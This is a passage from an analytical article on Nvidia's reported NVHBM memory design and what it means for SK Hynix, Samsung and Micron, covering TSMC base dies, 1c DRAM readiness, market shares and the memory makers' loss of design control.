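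The second story is about packaging. At Hot Chips in August, an SK Hynix vice president said the company was comparing TSMC's CoWoS with Intel's EMIB. CoWoS is in short supply, so SK Hynix has a practical reason to look at alternatives. Zhang cites forecasts that TSMC will raise its CoWoS capacity from 115,000–140,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 170,000 in 2027. EMIB connects finished stacks to a processor, so SK Hynix could support it and still buy every base die from TSMC.

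Reuters reported on 16 September that SK Hynix and Intel were discussing whether to make memory chips in the United States (Jo, 2026, *SK hynix in talks with Intel over US memory production*). SK Hynix might lease part of Intel's unfinished site in Ohio, or form a venture with Intel and large cloud companies. The talks were exploratory, and the companies had not decided what type of memory to make. SK Hynix confirmed only that it was reviewing additional production sites.

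### Micron's move to TSMC

Micron announced its own move to TSMC on 23 September 2025, about a year before Hsiao's article. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said TSMC would manufacture the base die for both standard and customised HBM4E. The "next-generation" base die is therefore the one for HBM4E. Micron's HBM4 keeps its in-house base die, and Mehrotra said HBM4 samples ran at over 11 gigabits per second per pin and delivered more than 2.8 terabytes per second.

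The announcement came 11 months before Nvidia unveiled NVHBM and also covers standard memory, so Micron evidently had its own reasons to use TSMC. But Mehrotra did not name a process. If Micron chose an older process for standard HBM4E, it would need a different TSMC base die for NVHBM.

Micron plans to increase HBM4E production in 2027, starting with a JEDEC-standard version and adding customised ones later, according to S&P Global (2026). It would therefore have some experience of stacking DRAM on TSMC's base dies before it made NVHBM. This sequence also suggests that Micron's NVHBM would not arrive before late 2027, unless Nvidia persuaded it to change plans.

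The published accounts don't include SK Hynix's or Micron's answer to Nvidia's request. Huang, for instance, reports only that Samsung agreed. SK Hynix and Micron have little reason to object to TSMC itself, so they may have agreed too, and the newspaper may not have considered that newsworthy. They could still object to the 3nm process, the price or Nvidia's control of the design.

### Who is ready for 1c DRAM

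Micron calls 1c DRAM "1γ" (1-gamma). Samsung and SK Hynix call the previous generation 1b, and Micron calls it 1β. The table combines Micron's statements with the processes reported by TrendForce, Herald Business and S&P Global.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 core dies | 1c | 1b | 1β |
| HBM4 base die | Own 4nm | TSMC 12nm | In-house |
| HBM4E core dies | 1c | 1c (expected) | 1γ (planned) |
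| Standard HBM4E base die | Own 4nm | TSMC 12nm (forecast) | TSMC, process not given |
| Changes from HBM4 to the reported NVHBM | Foundry and process | Process and DRAM | Foundry, process and DRAM |

Samsung is the only one of the three that already ships HBM with 1c core dies, and it will have about a year of experience with them by the time SK Hynix and Micron follow.

Micron is not as far behind as the table suggests. In September 2025 it said that it had been the first company to ship 1γ DRAM, and that yields had matured 50% faster than in the previous generation. It was already selling 1γ memory for servers and PCs. It still has to learn to make this DRAM with TSVs, thin it and stack it.

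The request for 1c DRAM need not delay NVHBM, because SK Hynix and Micron already planned to use it in HBM4E. If TrendForce's forecast holds, SK Hynix could first put its new core dies on a familiar 12nm base die, then change the base die about half a year later. That is safer than changing both at once because engineers can trace early faults more easily. But if the standard product is delayed, SK Hynix would have to delay NVHBM too or make both changes together.

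A competitor that starts late also needs more wafer capacity. If, for example, 80% of Samsung's core dies work and only 60% of the competitor's do, the competitor needs a third more wafers for the same number of good dies (0.80 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.33). HBM already takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to S&P Global. Liang (2026) reports in *Micron* that the company's executives expect little new memory supply before 2028, so for now the extra wafers would have to come from other products that sell easily.

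### How the three divide the market

In December 2024, SK Hynix had almost 50% of the HBM market and sold most of its HBM to Nvidia, according to Nomad76. Its rivals have gained ground since. Micron said its HBM share would match its share of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2025, and Samsung believes it reached the same goal a year later. In May 2026, the investment bank UBS predicted that Samsung could catch up with SK Hynix in HBM in 2027, according to a headline on Zhang's news site, Wallstreetcn.

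The statements from Micron and Samsung allow a rough inference about SK Hynix, because the three companies supply practically all HBM. If Samsung and Micron both had the same share in HBM as in DRAM, SK Hynix's HBM share would equal its DRAM share plus that of the small DRAM makers that sell almost no HBM. SK Hynix would then have lost most of its special lead in HBM, although it could still be the largest supplier. The inference is rough because the two statements are a year apart and Micron's share may have changed in the meantime.

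Nvidia does not publish how it divides its memory orders among suppliers, and the accounts of the October report give no split for NVHBM. Jensen Huang called SK Hynix Nvidia's largest memory partner in June 2026, but that does not show how far it leads the other suppliers. Current shares are also a poor guide to NVHBM because each supplier would have to qualify a new product.

### Whether SK Hynix loses its lead

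On 2 September, *엔비디아가 바꾼 HBM 룰…삼성 '수직통합'·SK '개방연합' 격돌* (Seo [서], 2026) described a contest between Samsung's vertical integration and SK Hynix's open alliance. If the October report is right, Samsung will make NVHBM in much the same way as SK Hynix. This could mean that SK Hynix loses the lead it gained from its partnership with TSMC, and that the suppliers will now compete only on core dies, stacking and price.

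The conclusion is partly right, because SK Hynix would lose the chance to offer Nvidia a better base die than Samsung's, which a 3nm die of its own might have been. But SK Hynix's lead did not come from TSMC's base dies, since it still made all its base dies itself in 2024, when it had almost half the market. Its first TSMC base die, in HBM4, uses an older process than Samsung's. Micron had also arranged to use TSMC before Nvidia announced NVHBM, so SK Hynix was already losing its special position.

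Competition on core dies would favour Samsung at first, because of its experience with 1c, but competition on stacking may favour SK Hynix. At Hot Chips, Samsung focused on giving the base die more functions, while SK Hynix focused on packaging and on the heat and bending of taller stacks, as Lee Hyung-doo (이형두, 2026) reports in *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시*. Nvidia decides what the base die does in NVHBM, but each memory maker still has to solve the packaging, heat and bending problems. SK Hynix's bonding method also removes heat well, which matters more with Nvidia's controller underneath. Price will matter less while memory is scarce.

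SK Hynix may also keep an advantage because it knows how to work with TSMC's parts. Chen argued in September that NVHBM strengthens a three-way partnership in which Nvidia designs, TSMC makes the base die and SK Hynix stacks the memory. SK Hynix would get long-term orders that hold back its competitors, but lose some freedom to set its own prices. Chen also saw a risk that TSMC's own stacking methods would gradually reduce SK Hynix's role.

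Since HBM4, SK Hynix has had to bond its DRAM to TSMC's base dies and work out with TSMC which company caused a fault. Samsung would have to learn to do both for NVHBM. How much SK Hynix's experience helps it depends mainly on early yields. In the bonding model used earlier, if 99% of SK Hynix's bonds and 98% of Samsung's succeeded at first, SK Hynix would get about 13% more 12-layer stacks from the same number of dies.

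But this kind of advantage disappears once the other supplier improves its bonding. Some of SK Hynix's experience also won't carry over, because a 3nm die with a controller has different hot spots and may bend differently from a simple 12nm one. SK Hynix also has to learn to stack 1c core dies, which Samsung already does. Its history with TSMC will therefore probably help in the first months of production, but much less after that. Micron has the most to learn, but it can learn some of it on standard HBM4E.

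### What the memory makers lose if Nvidia owns the design

SK Hynix has its own idea for the base die, which is to give it some computing functions. On 1 September, its vice president Kim Ho-sik told the Semicon Taiwan trade show that this could make a language model run up to 5.15 times as fast, according to Kwon (권, 2026), in *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*. The memory would do some of the work itself and send less data to the GPU. Kim's figure is a vendor's best case, but even a much smaller gain would give customers a reason to choose SK Hynix.

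SK Hynix could add such functions to NVHBM only if Nvidia agreed. To keep the memory uniform, Nvidia would have to either leave them out or give them to Samsung and Micron as well. SK Hynix could still sell its own design to other customers.

Micron told investors in September 2025 that it expected higher gross margins on HBM4E with a customised base die than on the standard version. Three months later, in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron described customised HBM4E as a further opportunity to differentiate itself. Both statements predate NVHBM. When Micron develops a base die with a customer, rivals find it harder to win that customer away, but an NVHBM base die would be the same whether the customer bought from Micron or Samsung.

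The memory makers could also lose design skills. A company that receives a finished base-die design learns less about how AI chips use memory, which makes it harder to propose improvements. SK Hynix seems determined to keep a role in design. Kwon reports that its American subsidiary has been recruiting engineers since August to work with American customers on designing logic dies for 3D stacked DRAM. SK Hynix has not said which foundry would make the dies.

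SK Hynix also would not be free to look for a cheaper foundry for NVHBM. If it had to buy the base dies from TSMC itself, it would bear the rising cost that reportedly made Intel attractive, but it could not use Intel. If Nvidia bought the dies, SK Hynix would avoid that cost but could not earn a profit margin on them.

The technology site Wccftech claims in a headline, relayed by NewMaxx (2026) in *With The HBM Base Die Costing 3-4x As Much As The Core*, that NVHBM lets Nvidia capture most of HBM's value and reduces the three memory makers to commodity suppliers. The cost ratio in the headline does not support the claim about value. If the base die costs three to four times as much as a core die, it accounts for at most a quarter of the total die cost in a 12-layer stack. Even if a 3nm version cost twice as much, its share would be 33% to 40%, and TSMC would receive much of that money because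 it makes the die.

The comparison with commodities is more persuasive. Blackwood's *SK Hynix bets HBM, wins Nvidia jackpot* credits SK Hynix with taking memory out of commodity pricing by treating HBM as a custom product. NVHBM would partly reverse this, since customers could compare three suppliers of the same design on price and delivery.

The memory makers would at least not have to pay to design their own controller for Nvidia, and Nvidia would presumably be responsible for faults in its controller. Commodity suppliers can also earn a great deal during a shortage, as all three memory makers do now. The loss of control will cost them more once the shortage eases, perhaps from 2028, since Micron expects little new supply before then.
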